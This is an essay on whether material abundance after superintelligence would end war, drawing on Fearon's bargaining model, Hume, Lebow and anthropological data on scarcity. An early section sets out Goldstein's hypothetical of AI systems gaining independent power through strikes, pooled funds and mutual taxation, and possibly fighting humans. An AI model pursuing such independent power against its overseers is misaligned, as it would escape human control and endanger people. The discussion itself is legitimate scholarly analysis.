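# Would humans fight each other, or AI, after superintelligence? What the history of conflict suggests

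## What is being asked, and why do wars happen at all?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Many people who expect it also expect it to bring post-scarcity, a state of material abundance in which everyone can have the ordinary goods of a comfortable life at negligible cost. Some also infer that people would then have nothing to fight for, so war would have no cause. Political thinkers have long asked whether abundance brings peace, and a large body of research on the causes of war bears on the question.

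War here means organised violence between groups, such as states, factions, ethnic groups or bands. It does not include crime between individuals, which has its own causes. No society has had both material abundance and a superintelligence, so any claim about how such a society would behave is an extrapolation from theories of war, past conflicts, or the behaviour of people who already had plenty.

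### Three possible worlds

Who might fight whom depends on who holds power once superintelligent AI exists.

If humans stay in control, AI systems do what some person, company or government tells them to do, however clever they are. They are tools, sources of wealth and things to fight over, so the question is whether humans would go on fighting each other. A crowd might still wreck a data centre, but that would be because of a dispute with its owners.

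In a world of shared power, AI systems pursue their own goals and have enough resources to defend them. Humans could still fight each other, and they could also fight AI. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, sketches how AI systems might gain this power, though nothing he describes has happened. They could begin with labor strikes at the companies that employ them, then pool money for common projects, and later tax one another to pay for protection against hostile humans and rogue AIs. They would not need a state to go to war, since most wars today are civil wars. Goldstein thinks humans and AI could fight one too, like two ethnic groups in the same country.

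Under AI rule, AI would hold all the power and humans would keep only what it let them keep. Humans could fight each other only as far as AI allowed, and a clash between humans and AI would hardly count as a war. Goldstein leaves such lopsided cases out of his analysis because strategic models of conflict don't apply to people who step on ant-hills. In *Of Justice*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a similar relation, with humans living among rational creatures too weak in body and mind to resist them. He thought humans would owe these creatures gentle treatment but not justice, and the creatures would hold their possessions only by permission. Under AI rule, humans would be the weak creatures. But a stronger party can easily overrate the gap. Hume noted that Europeans had imagined themselves this far above the native peoples of America and had thrown off all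 restraints of justice in dealing with them.

Intelligence alone would not determine which of these worlds came about. A superintelligence without money, machines or allies might hold little power. Shared power might be a short stage on the way to AI rule.

### Would plenty bring peace?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the optimistic premise when he discussed his book *Deep Utopia* (2024). In Big Think's *Philosopher Nick Bostrom’s predictions on life in an AI utopia*, he says that people find it easier to be generous after a windfall than when there is not enough for everybody and the question is who will starve. He says AI could supply "an enormously big pie". The article goes further and presents scarcity as a main driver of all human conflict. As evidence, it cites a 1954 experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif brought two groups of eleven-year-old boys to camps in Oklahoma,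 where they came to blows once he made them compete for limited resources. Bostrom's own claim is more modest, because it concerns generosity, which a rich person can still withhold. His book also makes the age of abundance depend on "the right economic policies".

Hume had already taken this idea to its limit by imagining that nature supplied everyone with whatever the "most voracious appetites" could want. Nobody would then divide goods into mine and yours, because anyone who lost something could easily replace it. Justice, by which Hume chiefly meant the rules of property, would be useless. He pointed out that people leave air and water in common wherever both are plentiful. He thought extreme want also suspends the rules, because nobody can be expected to respect property after a shipwreck or in a starving city under siege. Most societies live between these two extremes, where the rules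 are useful.

This falls short of predicting peace. Hume imagined an abundance that satisfies every appetite, whereas material abundance covers only the ordinary goods of a comfortable life, and a person can have all of those and still want to rule. Hume did think that the other social virtues would flourish amid plenty, but he called this evident and gave no argument for it. In his retelling, the poets' golden age did not depend on plenty alone. It had rivers of wine and milk, but he counted it a greater advantage that avarice, ambition, cruelty and selfishness were unknown.

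Aristotle had argued the other side in the *Politics*, some two thousand years before Hume. Phaleas had proposed equalising property in land, and Aristotle granted that this would reduce quarrels among citizens, but only a little. It would stop petty crimes, but the greatest crimes come from excess rather than need: "Men do not become tyrants in order that they may not suffer cold." Nobles rebel because they think they deserve more than an equal share of honours. Ordinary people also keep wanting more. They were once content with a payment of two obols, he observed, but asked for more when that became customary. Aristotle was answering a proposal for equality rather than a promise of plenty for all, so only part of his argument applies here. His point about honours does, because an honour loses most of its value when everyone has it.

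The disagreement came up again when Albert Einstein, at the invitation of the League of Nations, asked Sigmund Freud whether anything could free humanity from war. Einstein and Freud (1932), in *Why War?*, agreed that people have an instinct for hatred and destruction, which leaders can easily rouse. Freud therefore regarded the Bolshevik hope of ending aggression by meeting everyone's material needs as an illusion, according to an encyclopedia entry on the exchange, also titled *Why War?*. He wrote that the one sure way to end war was a central authority with enough force to impose its verdicts. Freud's theory of instincts is poor evidence, and he himself called it "mythological", but his objection to the Bolshevik plan holds without it if some people will fight for something other than goods.

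Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) names three principal causes of quarrel in human nature: competition, diffidence (distrust) and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence for safety, and glory for reputation, over trifles such as a word, a smile or a different opinion. Bostrom and Hume are talking about gain, and Aristotle's nobles want reputation. Distrust can take hold even of people who want nothing from their neighbours. Hobbes argued that because some men enjoy conquest for its own sake, others who would gladly live "at ease within modest bounds" must increase their own power or be conquered. It therefore takes only a few people seeking glory to make everyone else arm.

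Material abundance acts directly on gain. Any effect it has on fear or reputation must come by a longer route.

### War as a failed bargain

Aristotle also tells a story about the price of war. When Autophradates was about to besiege the town of Atarneus, a man named Eubulus told him to work out how long the siege would take and what it would cost. Eubulus then offered to leave at once for a smaller sum, and Autophradates called off the siege.

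Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, turned this kind of reckoning into a puzzle. War is costly, and both sides know this beforehand, so both would do better to reach the same settlement without fighting. Pointing to what a state had to gain from war therefore explains very little without a reason why it could not get a comparable result by negotiation. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that this approach, called the bargaining model of war, has replaced the older view that states simply fight for victory in widely used textbooks. The model treats war as a costly gamble over a disputed good, which means that some peaceful division of the good is better for both sides.

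In Fearon's example, two sides dispute how to divide $100. War would cost each side $20 and give it an even chance of winning the whole sum. Each side would win $50 on average, so war is worth $30 to it after the cost. Any split that gives each side more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting would.

More generally, suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a good worth 1, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. The winner takes the whole good, minus the fraction d that the war destroys.

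- A can expect p(1 − d) from war, so A accepts any peaceful share of at least p(1 − d).
- B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d), so B accepts any division that leaves A at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).
- The divisions between these two limits form the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting.

Suppose A's chance of winning, p, is 0.5, and war would destroy a share of the good, d, equal to 0.2. A then insists on at least 40% of the good, and B will let A have up to 60%. The gap between these limits always equals d, whatever the value of p. If A's chance of winning falls to 30%, the limits fall to 24% and 44%, but the range is still 20 points wide. Relative strength therefore determines who gets the better deal, while the destruction war would cause makes a deal possible. (Goldstein uses this version too, but his paper misprints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d),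 which is B's own return from war.) Having more of the good to divide doesn't change these percentages unless it also changes p, d or the value each side puts on an additional share.

Fearon's argument needs three assumptions, none of which he thinks is especially strong. The first is that there is some true probability that A would win a war, even if nobody knows it. The second is that neither side likes risk for its own sake. A leader who did would resemble a compulsive gambler, and Fearon can think of only Hitler as a possible case. The third is that the good in dispute can be divided.

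The model also shows when bargaining stops working. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev points out in *National Security Strategy* that even a side certain to lose can keep something, because it can still inflict losses on the winner. If p is 1 and d is 0.2, A will settle for 80%, which leaves B up to 20%. As d, the cost of war, falls towards zero, so does B's share, as in the ant-hill example. A rough test for telling shared power from AI rule is therefore whether humans could still inflict serious losses in a fight.

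If the model is right, most disputes, even bitter ones, should end without war, and by and large they do. Lake and Wan note that most pairs of states have never fought each other, including some with real conflicts of interest. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, the economist Christopher Blattman described two gangs in a prison in Medellín, Colombia, that fell out over a game of billiards. One side opened fire, both called up their allies, and some revenge killings followed. Then the larger gangs above them stopped the fighting because a war would have ruined the drug trade. Blattman compares people who study only wars to doctors who forget that healthy people exist. The same reasoning had led him to predict, wrongly, that Russia would not invade Ukraine.

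### How bargaining fails

Since wars happen, something must sometimes keep the two sides from reaching a deal that both would prefer to war. Fearon considers three obstacles: information failures, commitment problems and indivisible goods.

An information failure occurs when the sides disagree about who would win or about what each would endure. In the $100 example, if each side felt certain of victory, each would demand at least $80, and no split could satisfy both. Milder disagreement can also rule out a deal. If A rates its own chances higher than B rates them, the bargaining range disappears once the gap between the two estimates exceeds d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the good that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the good, the threshold is 25 percentage points.

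Russia and Japan faced this problem in 1904, in a dispute over Korea and Manchuria. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces, and it knew how much its own army had improved. If Japan had told the Russians this, they would have had no reason to believe it, since a weak Japan would have made the same claim. Explaining how Japan planned to win would also have made the plan less likely to work. So the Tsar's government held out for terms that Japan would not accept. Slantchev argues that fighting eventually supplies the missing information, which is one reason most wars end long before either side is helpless.

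Fearon questions this mechanism, at least for military strength. Rational leaders who meet unexpected firmness should conclude that the enemy is stronger than they had thought and become less confident of winning, but he knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in a crisis. Misjudgement may therefore explain more wars than secrecy does.

A commitment problem can cause a war even when both sides agree on all the facts. It arises when one side cannot be trusted to keep a deal that both prefer to war, usually because of a power shift, a change over time in each side's chance of winning. Suppose B's chance of victory is 70% this year and 30% in every later year, and war again destroys a fifth of the good. If B fights now, it can expect 56% of the good each year from then on. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole good this year, and after that A is the stronger side and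 need offer only 24%. Over ten years, B can expect 5.6 times the good's yearly value from war but at most 3.16 times from peace, so it attacks. Both sides would have been better off without war if B had received a steady share between 56% and 76%. A would gladly promise such a share today, but nothing would make A keep the promise once it became stronger.

The result is a preventive war, in which a side that expects to be weaker later chooses to fight now. On Fearon's account, that side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans against Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary, and Germany would have had little reason to trust a Russian promise of restraint. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk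 war, but Fearon does not claim that it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

Indivisible goods are the least convincing of the three obstacles. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which could not be divided. But the two candidates could in principle have taken turns, or one side could have paid the other to give way. States have often bought and sold what they might have fought over, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out building contracts. Fearon concludes that when a good cannot be divided, the reason is usually politics and custom, not the good itself. Powell (2006) treats indivisibility as a commitment problem. A coin toss for the throne would give each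 side a fair chance without a war, if each could rely on the other to accept the result. Lake and Wan find indivisibility slightly more plausible where religious or nationalist belief ties people to a particular piece of land.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats each side as a single rational actor that bears the losses from its own wars, but real rulers often send other people to die. Fearon considered this very important in practice and set it aside only to keep his question clear. Einstein made it the first part of his answer to the problem of war. He wrote to Freud that in every nation a small, determined group sees war and the arms trade as a chance to get ahead. Slantchev adds that a ruler who is about to lose office may gamble on a war to keep it.

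In Fearon's version of the model, the bargaining range is as wide as the two sides' combined costs of war. A ruler who profits from war has a negative cost, and if his profit is larger than the enemy's cost, there is no range left.

People who hate the enemy or enjoy fighting may see the costs of war as small, or even as part of the attraction, and Fearon's argument holds only if nobody fights for pleasure. Passion can also distort estimates of who would win, as when leaders come to believe their own speeches about their soldiers' courage. Lake and Wan see doubts about the rationality of decision-makers as the main challenge to the theory. Some researchers have tried to include flawed judgement in the models, while others still assume rationality but look at what leaders, as distinct from their countries, stood to gain.

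## Did scarcity cause the wars of the past?

The bargaining model explains how a dispute turns into a war, but not what people fight over. The usual answer is scarce resources. If that is right, material abundance should remove most of the reason for war.

Scarcity could have caused past wars in two senses. It may have triggered them, in which case people should fight more in lean years and poor places. Or it may have been a necessary condition for war, as oxygen is for fire, without determining when wars started. Nearly everyone was poor for nearly all of history, so poverty alone cannot explain why one generation fought and the next did not. This is a problem for the first view but not for the second, which predicts only that people with plenty will not fight. We can test the second view by finding groups that had enough and checking whether they fought anyway.

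### Fear of shortage

To test whether shortages cause war, the anthropologists Ember and Ember (1992), in *Resource Unpredictability, Mistrust, and War*, used a standard sample of 186 mostly pre-industrial societies, from bands of foragers to farming states. Two people independently read ethnographers' accounts of each society and rated how often it fought. They also rated its food problems over a 25-year period. The Embers generally set aside societies that outside powers, usually colonial ones, had forced to stop fighting. More than 70% of the rest fought every year, according to the Embers' later review of their work, *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* (2004).

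The Embers separated two kinds of food problem. Chronic scarcity is regular hardship, such as a few hungry months before each harvest. The threat of disaster is a history of droughts, floods or pests that destroy food unpredictably. Chronic scarcity did not predict how often a society fought once the Embers allowed for other factors, but the threat of disaster predicted it strongly. In societies without a state, the correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. Societies that remembered disasters but had suffered none during the 25 years fought about as often as those that had just been hit. Winners almost always took land or other resources, even when they had no shortage at the time.

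The Embers concluded from this that people went to war mainly because they feared losses they expected but could not predict, and wanted a reserve against them. Fear of other people also mattered, though less. Societies that taught children to mistrust their neighbours fought more, and this teaching and the threat of disaster together accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how often stateless societies fought.

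These effects are large for social science, but they are only correlations. The Embers reduced the threat of disaster to a yes-or-no measure after noticing that any threat at all went with frequent war, and choosing a measure after seeing the data can make a result look stronger than it is. Taking land after a victory fits their explanation, but it also fits opportunism. The pattern was weaker when they included states, which they suggest is because a state can send surplus food to a stricken district and may worry about losing things other than food.

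Carol Ember and her colleagues later repeated the test on about 40 cultures in eastern Africa. Unpredictable shortages were again associated with more war in stateless societies, but most of the relationships were reversed in societies with states. Evidence from livestock raids in Kenya is also mixed. Witsenburg and Adano found in 2009 that raids in the dry Marsabit District killed the most people in wet months and wet years, when food should have been easier to find.

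If the Embers are right, abundance would have to be dependable as well as large to prevent war. People who had everything they needed could still arm themselves if they feared that the supply might fail, or that whoever controlled it might cut them off. It is a long extrapolation from villages that feared drought to rich societies that depend on machines, but the fear is of the same kind.

### Poor land and old wounds

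Many ethnographers arrived after contact with Europeans had already changed the societies they described, but skeletons provide evidence from before that contact. *Resource scarcity drives lethal aggression among prehistoric hunter-gatherers in central California* (Allen, Bettinger and colleagues, 2016) used burial records from a region where foragers lived in many small independent groups. The records covered 3,939 skeletons from 19 territories, dating from roughly AD 420 to 1720. For each territory, the researchers calculated the share of the dead with wounds from arrows or other sharp weapons. About 94% of these wounds dated from around the time of death, so most were probably fatal. The researchers then compared each territory's share with how much plant life the land supports, according to satellite data, and with how complex the group's political leadership had been.

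In territories with poorer land, a larger share of the dead had such wounds. Productivity alone accounted for about 30% of the variation between territories. Political complexity made no significant difference once the researchers took productivity into account. This is evidence against the idea that violence came mainly from powerful leaders who forced others to fight. Blows to the skull, most of which were not clearly fatal, did not vary with either productivity or political complexity.

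Despite the paper's title, Allen and colleagues are not sure that scarcity was to blame. If people spread out until everyone could get about the same amount of food for the same effort, then those on poor land lived further apart but were no hungrier than those on rich land. They would have roamed larger territories with vague borders and known less about which neighbours would punish a trespasser. On this reading, some of the killings came from misunderstandings, much like the information failures in Fearon's model of war. Researchers also can't tell from a skeleton whether someone died in war or was murdered, since an arrow leaves the same mark either way.

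A later comparison points the other way. McCool, Vernon and colleagues (2022), in *Subsistence strategy mediates ecological drivers of human violence*, found that the link between resources and violence depends on how people get their food. Among foragers and people who mix foraging with farming, violence was highest in productive environments. Brian Codding worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival groups of researchers. One possible explanation is that rich land is more worth the risk of seizing than desert.

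The oldest finds cannot settle whether scarcity caused wars, because each site records a single event and researchers are guessing at its cause. *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence*, a study of a burial in South Africa, reviews the best-known sites. At Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, people buried at least 13,400 years ago had many wounds, and some researchers suggest that an unstable climate had driven groups to fight over territory. At Nataruk in Kenya, archaeologists found what they took to be a small band of foragers killed about 10,000 years ago, but critics argue that some of the damage to the bones happened after death.

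### Fighting in rich places

The peoples of the Northwest Coast of North America, such as the Tlingit and the Haida, are the standard example of foragers who had plenty of food but still fought. Salmon, halibut and shellfish fed large permanent villages with hereditary nobles. Warriors raided other villages by canoe, often to capture slaves. By some estimates, slaves made up as much as a quarter of some communities.

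Scholars disagree about what drove the raids. The anthropologist Ferguson (1990) warned in *Explaining War* that analysts could trace the same war to political status, women, natural resources or trade, depending on the questions they began with. In his own 1984 work on the Northwest Coast, he stressed resources. Food was plentiful on average, but some groups had much better salmon streams than others, and a run could fail. Groups also fought to control trade.

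Leland Donald, in *Aboriginal Slavery on the Northwest Coast of North America* (1997), argued that slaves did important work and were not just status symbols. A salmon run lasts only a few weeks, and the fish must be caught, cleaned and dried before they rot. The abundance of fish therefore made labour scarce, and raiders captured people to do the work. If machines could do all such work cheaply, this reason for raiding would disappear. But slaves also displayed a noble's rank, and machines would not remove that reason for raiding.

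The Northwest Coast is therefore good evidence against the view that only hungry people fight. It is weaker evidence against the oxygen theory, since these villages had plenty of food but not of everything their members wanted.

Chimpanzees offer a different kind of test, because property law, ideology and ambitious kings can't explain their fighting. In *Nature* in 2014, Wilson and colleagues reported 152 killings, some seen and others inferred or suspected, in 18 communities that researchers had watched for up to five decades. About two thirds were attacks on members of other communities, and the attackers typically outnumbered the victims by eight to one. Some scientists had suspected that people caused the violence by feeding chimpanzees or cutting down forest, but the rate of killing did not depend on such disturbance. Communities with more males killed more often. Attackers who outnumber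 their victims by eight to one risk very little, and in the bargaining model a side that can fight at almost no risk has little reason to hold back.

The Ngogo community in Uganda's Kibale National Park is the best example of violence among well-fed chimpanzees. Its forest is rich in fruit, and in 2017 researchers put life expectancy there at about 33 years, far above that of other chimpanzee communities and close to that of human foragers. Ngogo males still killed about 21 of their neighbours over ten years, and the community then enlarged its territory by 22%, as Mitani, Watts and Amsler reported in 2010. More land means more food and room for more offspring, so a group can gain from an attack even if nobody in it is hungry.

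*Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the community, the largest known, then split permanently in two. *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (University of Texas at Austin, 2026) recounts the years of attacks between former companions that followed. By April 2026, the known dead were seven adult males and 17 infants, and the fighting was still going on, according to *Animals in combat mode* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

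Such splits are very rare in chimpanzees, occurring perhaps once every 500 years in a given community. The only earlier report came from Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, where researchers had been feeding the chimpanzees, so scientists have long argued over whether that split was natural. At Ngogo, the evidence suggests that human influence was not the cause, according to the University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (2026). The smaller but more tightly knit group did most of the attacking, according to Arizona State University's *Rare, violent rift discovered in Ngogo chimpanzee group from 'Chimp Empire'* (2026), in which one of the scientists said that the new group identities "overrode cooperative relationships that existed for years".

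Food may still have played a part. A rich forest lets a community grow, and a very large community may compete for food and mates. The resemblance to people is also easy to overstate. John Mitani, who has studied these chimpanzees since 1995, told Dunn (2026) in *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?* that he does not share the common view that they mirror human conflict. Chimpanzees cannot negotiate a border or sign a treaty, so even a perfect account of their violence would leave out most of what matters in the bargaining model.

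### What states fought over

Historians of states have far better records, including the letters of the people who chose war. In *War*, a chapter of *Peace and War*, the political scientist Holsti (1991) identified the issues over which states fought in 177 wars and armed interventions from 1648 to 1989. Most of these conflicts involved several issues at once. Territory was at stake in more than half of the wars before 1815 but only about a quarter of those after 1945, when struggles to create new states became more prominent.

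This fits the scarcity theory, since land is limited and used to be the main source of wealth. It also fits other explanations, because a province is a tax base, a source of recruits, a buffer against invasion and a trophy. Frederick the Great of Prussia seized the rich Austrian province of Silesia in 1740, and later wrote that he was moved by interest, ambition and the wish to be talked about. Holsti's count would record a war over territory whichever of these motives mattered most.

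*The Past and Future of War* (Lebow 2010) counts the motives behind 94 wars between states since 1648, using the data behind Richard Ned Lebow's book *Why Nations Fight*. Each war caused more than 1,000 deaths and involved at least one great or rising power. Lebow used historians' accounts, and sometimes original documents, to judge why the states that began each war had done so. Some wars had more than one motive, so the total comes to 107 motives.

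| Motive | What Lebow includes | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Rank among states, honour | 62 | 58% |
| Security | Protecting territory, independence or a regime | 19 | 18% |
| Revenge | Mostly regaining land lost in an earlier war | 11 | 10% |
| Interest | Gaining wealth | 8 | 7% |
| Other | Domestic politics, colonial rebellions, Hitler's wars of aggression | 7 | 7% |

Interest, the motive closest to scarcity, ranks almost last among the motives for war. Most of the wars fought for it took place in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Lebow (2013), in *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security*, argues that rulers before Adam Smith and modern economics believed the world held a fixed amount of wealth, so one state could gain only if another lost. Wars for wealth all but ended once elites learned that industry and trade could increase the total. On this account,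 rulers gave up such wars because their idea of wealth changed, whether or not they had become richer. People surrounded by plenty might therefore still fight if they believed that every gain for a rival was a loss for themselves.

The pattern continues after 1945. *Why Nations Still Fight* (Lebow, 2025) covers all significant uses of force between states since then. In the *Introduction*, Lebow finds that very few had an identifiable economic motive. In many cases, the attacker lost access to markets and capital as a result.

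There are good reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Eric Moody, a US Air Force officer who reviewed *Why Nations Fight* for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, doubted that anyone could work out from secondary sources the motives of rulers who died centuries ago. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had doubted that counting war aims would reveal any pattern. Lebow replies that he counts motives, and that one aim can serve several of them. That is true, but it makes his task harder, because motives usually have to be inferred, while aims are often written down.

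The First World War shows how much Lebow's classification of motives depends on judgement. He believes Germany and Austria acted mainly for standing, but more conventional accounts stress security, so he recorded both motives. He says he favoured other motives over standing wherever he could, to avoid biasing the result towards his own theory. His totals are also slightly inconsistent, with eight wars fought for interest in one passage and nine in another.

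A rough check suggests that the main result would survive a good deal of recoding. If every case under "other" and Japan's attack of 1941 were moved to interest, interest would rise from 8 to 16, still far below 62. The data's omissions are a bigger weakness. Lebow looks at the states that started wars, so he does not count the security fears of those they attacked. He also leaves out civil wars and conquests of peoples whom European powers did not recognise as states. Colonists who wanted land and silver carried out many of these conquests, so a fuller count would probably attribute more wars to greed, though greed is not the same as scarcity.

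Neither Holsti nor Lebow can answer Fearon's question of why the sides failed to make a deal, whether a ruler wanted a province for food or for glory.

### Water and oil

Fresh water is the resource people can least do without, and many large rivers cross borders. If scarcity alone led states to war, they should often have fought over rivers. The geographer Aaron Wolf and his colleagues collected records of 1,831 dealings between states over shared water from 1948 to 1999. About two thirds were cooperative. Only 37 involved violence, and 30 of those were between Israel and its neighbours. States signed 157 water treaties in the same period. The most recent war Wolf found that was clearly fought over water took place some 4,500 years ago, between the Mesopotamian cities of Lagash and Umma.

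Water is easy to divide, and a country can use less of it, or import food instead of growing it. A country almost always loses less by signing a treaty than by invading, as the bargaining model would predict. But treaties don't prove that everyone is content. A strong state can get most of a river without fighting, because its weaker neighbours know they would lose a war. Wolf's figures also cover only conflicts between states, and herders and farmers within a country do kill each other over wells.

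Wolf and his colleagues found that dry climates did little to explain where states quarrelled. Disputes were more likely where conditions changed quickly, as when a state built a dam upstream, and no treaty or commission existed to deal with the change. This resembles the Embers' finding about drought. People cope better with a familiar shortage than with one a neighbour might suddenly create.

India and Pakistan divided the rivers of the Indus basin by treaty in 1960 and kept to it through several wars. India suspended the treaty in April 2025 after blaming Pakistan for an attack on tourists in Kashmir. The two countries exchanged missile and air strikes the following month. India was using water to put pressure on Pakistan in a dispute about Kashmir and terrorism.

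In *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), the political scientist Emily Meierding searched a century of conflicts for what she calls classic oil wars, in which a state starts a major conflict to seize oil. She found none, despite oil's reputation as a cause of war. States did skirmish over oil, but they never fought on a large scale for oil alone. Buying oil is much cheaper than conquering it, since a conqueror would have to pay for the invasion and then hold down a hostile population. Other states would probably retaliate, and oil companies might refuse to invest in the captured fields.

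Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 is the obvious counter-example. Lebow calls the pursuit of wealth "undoubtedly a major reason" for it. Meierding argues that Saddam Hussein invaded mainly because he believed the United States was trying to bring him down. Both could be partly right, since Iraq was deep in debt after its war with Iran and Hussein blamed Kuwait for driving down the price of oil. Whatever his motive, the result supports Meierding's point about the drawbacks of conquest, because an international coalition forced his army out within seven months.

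Oil can also contribute to wars that aren't fought over it. In 2013 the political scientist Jeff Colgan linked between a quarter and a half of the wars between states since 1973 to oil in some way. In one mechanism he describes, oil wealth rather than scarcity contributes to war, by giving an aggressive leader the money to fight and to stay in power if the war fails.

### Land for Germany, oil for Japan

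The Second World War provides the best evidence for the scarcity theory, because the leaders of two of the states that attacked their neighbours said openly that they lacked resources.

Adolf Hitler claimed that Germany needed *Lebensraum*, or living space, in eastern Europe. The Allied blockade in the First World War had caused hunger that killed hundreds of thousands of German civilians, so Germans had reason to fear being cut off from food supplies. In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler considered birth control, higher farm yields and export trade as ways to provide for a growing population, and rejected all three in favour of conquering land. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, its planners intended to feed the army from captured farmland and expected tens of millions of people to starve.

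Germany fought this war for food and land, but it was not starving and was one of the richer countries in the world. It had difficulty paying for imported food in the 1930s partly because it spent so much foreign currency on rearmament. The historian Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that Hitler measured Germany against the United States and believed it needed a territory on the same scale to match American power and living standards. Because the aim was to catch up with a rival, no fixed amount of food would have met it. Later events also disproved the claim that Germans needed the land. After 1945 West Germany took in about eight million refugees and expellees on a much smaller territory, and within a generation its people were richer than Germans had ever been.

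Lebow puts Hitler's wars in the "other" category because leading biographers and historians agree that his foreign policy defies rational explanation. That classification seems hasty. Belief in a coming shortage clearly shaped Hitler's war plans, even though the belief was false and racism determined who would suffer.

Japan's shortage was more concrete. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies in the summer of 1941. The Japanese navy had fuel for perhaps two years, and less if it fought. Japan's leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and to attack the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to keep it from interfering. This was a preventive war, because each month without oil would have left Japan weaker.

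But the United States had imposed the embargo because Japan was expanding by force in China and Indochina. Lebow says Japan created the problem itself, and Meierding sees the attack on the Indies as a campaign for oil within a war that Japan was already fighting. American leaders would probably have resumed sales if Japan had withdrawn from China. Japan's leaders refused to withdraw because they wanted to dominate Asia, and for that they needed an oil supply that no foreign government could cut off.

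The Japanese navy needed the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies to fight, though ordinary Japanese families could live comfortably without them. A state's demand for such resources depends on the strength of its rivals, so it has no natural limit, and cheap consumer goods would not satisfy it.

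## Do people fight less as they get richer?

The world was richer in 2025 than ever before, but it had more armed conflicts than in any other year since 1946. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states*. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. Thirteen were wars, meaning that each caused at least 1,000 battle deaths that year. In all, organised violence killed about 244,600 people, including those who died in massacres of civilians and in fights between groups such as drug cartels.

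The number of conflicts can reach a record without deaths doing the same, because UCDP counts any conflict that kills at least 25 people in battle in a year, so a border clash and the war in Ukraine each count as one. Rustad (2026) reports in *Conflict Trends* that conflicts involving states caused about 153,000 battle deaths, or just under 2 for every 100,000 people. HumanProgress, a website that argues life is getting better, puts the rate at 23 in 1953 and about 95% lower by 2016. The two figures come from different sources, so the comparison is rough, but the risk to an average person was clearly much higher in the early 1950s. The recent trend is still bad, as Rustad finds that the past five years had more battle deaths than the previous twenty combined.

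A richer world also doesn't mean that the people fighting are rich. The 65 conflicts took place in only 35 countries, and some of the worst-hit, such as Sudan and Myanmar, are poor. But five of the eight conflicts between states had a rich country on at least one side. NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* lists Israel fighting Iran, Syria and Yemen, and the United States and Britain fighting Yemen's Houthi movement. Russia, which the World Bank classed as high-income in 2024, was fighting Ukraine in a war that caused about 62% of the world's battle deaths. Wealth may do more to prevent civil wars than to prevent wars between states.

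### Poverty and civil war

Poor countries have far more civil wars than rich ones. *Civil War*, a review of the research by Blattman and Miguel (2010), calls this one of the most robust relationships in the field. Between 1960 and 2006, countries near the bottom of the income ranking had several times as many civil wars as those in the top quarter. Middle-income countries still faced a considerable risk.

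Some of these countries may be poor because they fought. War destroys roads, factories and schools, and it keeps children hungry. Blattman and Miguel give the example of the Democratic Republic of Congo, where surveys suggest that the civil war killed millions of people, mostly through hunger and disease. Bad government could also cause both poverty and war, in which case making a country richer under the same rulers might do little to prevent war.

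Researchers also disagree about how poverty would lead to war. The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler emphasise opportunity cost, the income or comfort a person gives up by fighting. A young man with a decent job has more to lose by joining a rebellion than one with no work. Fearon, whose bargaining model was discussed earlier, and the political scientist David Laitin put more weight on the weakness of poor states, whose feeble armies and few roads make it hard to stop a rebellion once it begins.

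If Collier and Hoeffler are right, comfort itself keeps people from taking up arms, so material abundance should reduce fighting. But if Fearon and Laitin are right, much of the peace inside rich countries comes from governments that could crush a revolt, and people living in abundance might still fight under a weak government.

### Rain and harvest prices

To test whether falling incomes cause civil conflict, researchers need something that changes incomes but that war cannot affect. *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) used rainfall. In the median African country, farmers irrigated only 1% of their cropland, so a dry year meant a poor harvest and slower growth. The study compared rainfall, growth and conflict in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. When growth fell by five percentage points, the chance of civil conflict in the following year rose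 by about 12 percentage points. These countries were in conflict about 27% of the time, so the risk rose by roughly half.

Miguel and colleagues were surprised to find that an economic slump raised the risk of conflict about as much in richer African countries as in poorer ones. If higher incomes protected against conflict, slumps should have raised the risk less in the richer countries. None of these countries was rich by world standards, however, so the result is weak evidence about people who could lose a tenth of their income and still live well.

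The economist Antonio Ciccone challenged the study in 2011. Miguel and colleagues had measured the change in rainfall from one year to the next, which can show a sharp drop either because the second year was dry or because the first was unusually wet. Ciccone found that the result came mostly from wet years, because conflict tended to break out two years after them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that drought makes people poor and poor people rebel. He also found no link between rainfall and conflict in newer data. Miguel and Satyanath replied that their result held for the original period if they used the amount of rain instead of the change, and that economic growth in Africa had since come to depend less on rain.

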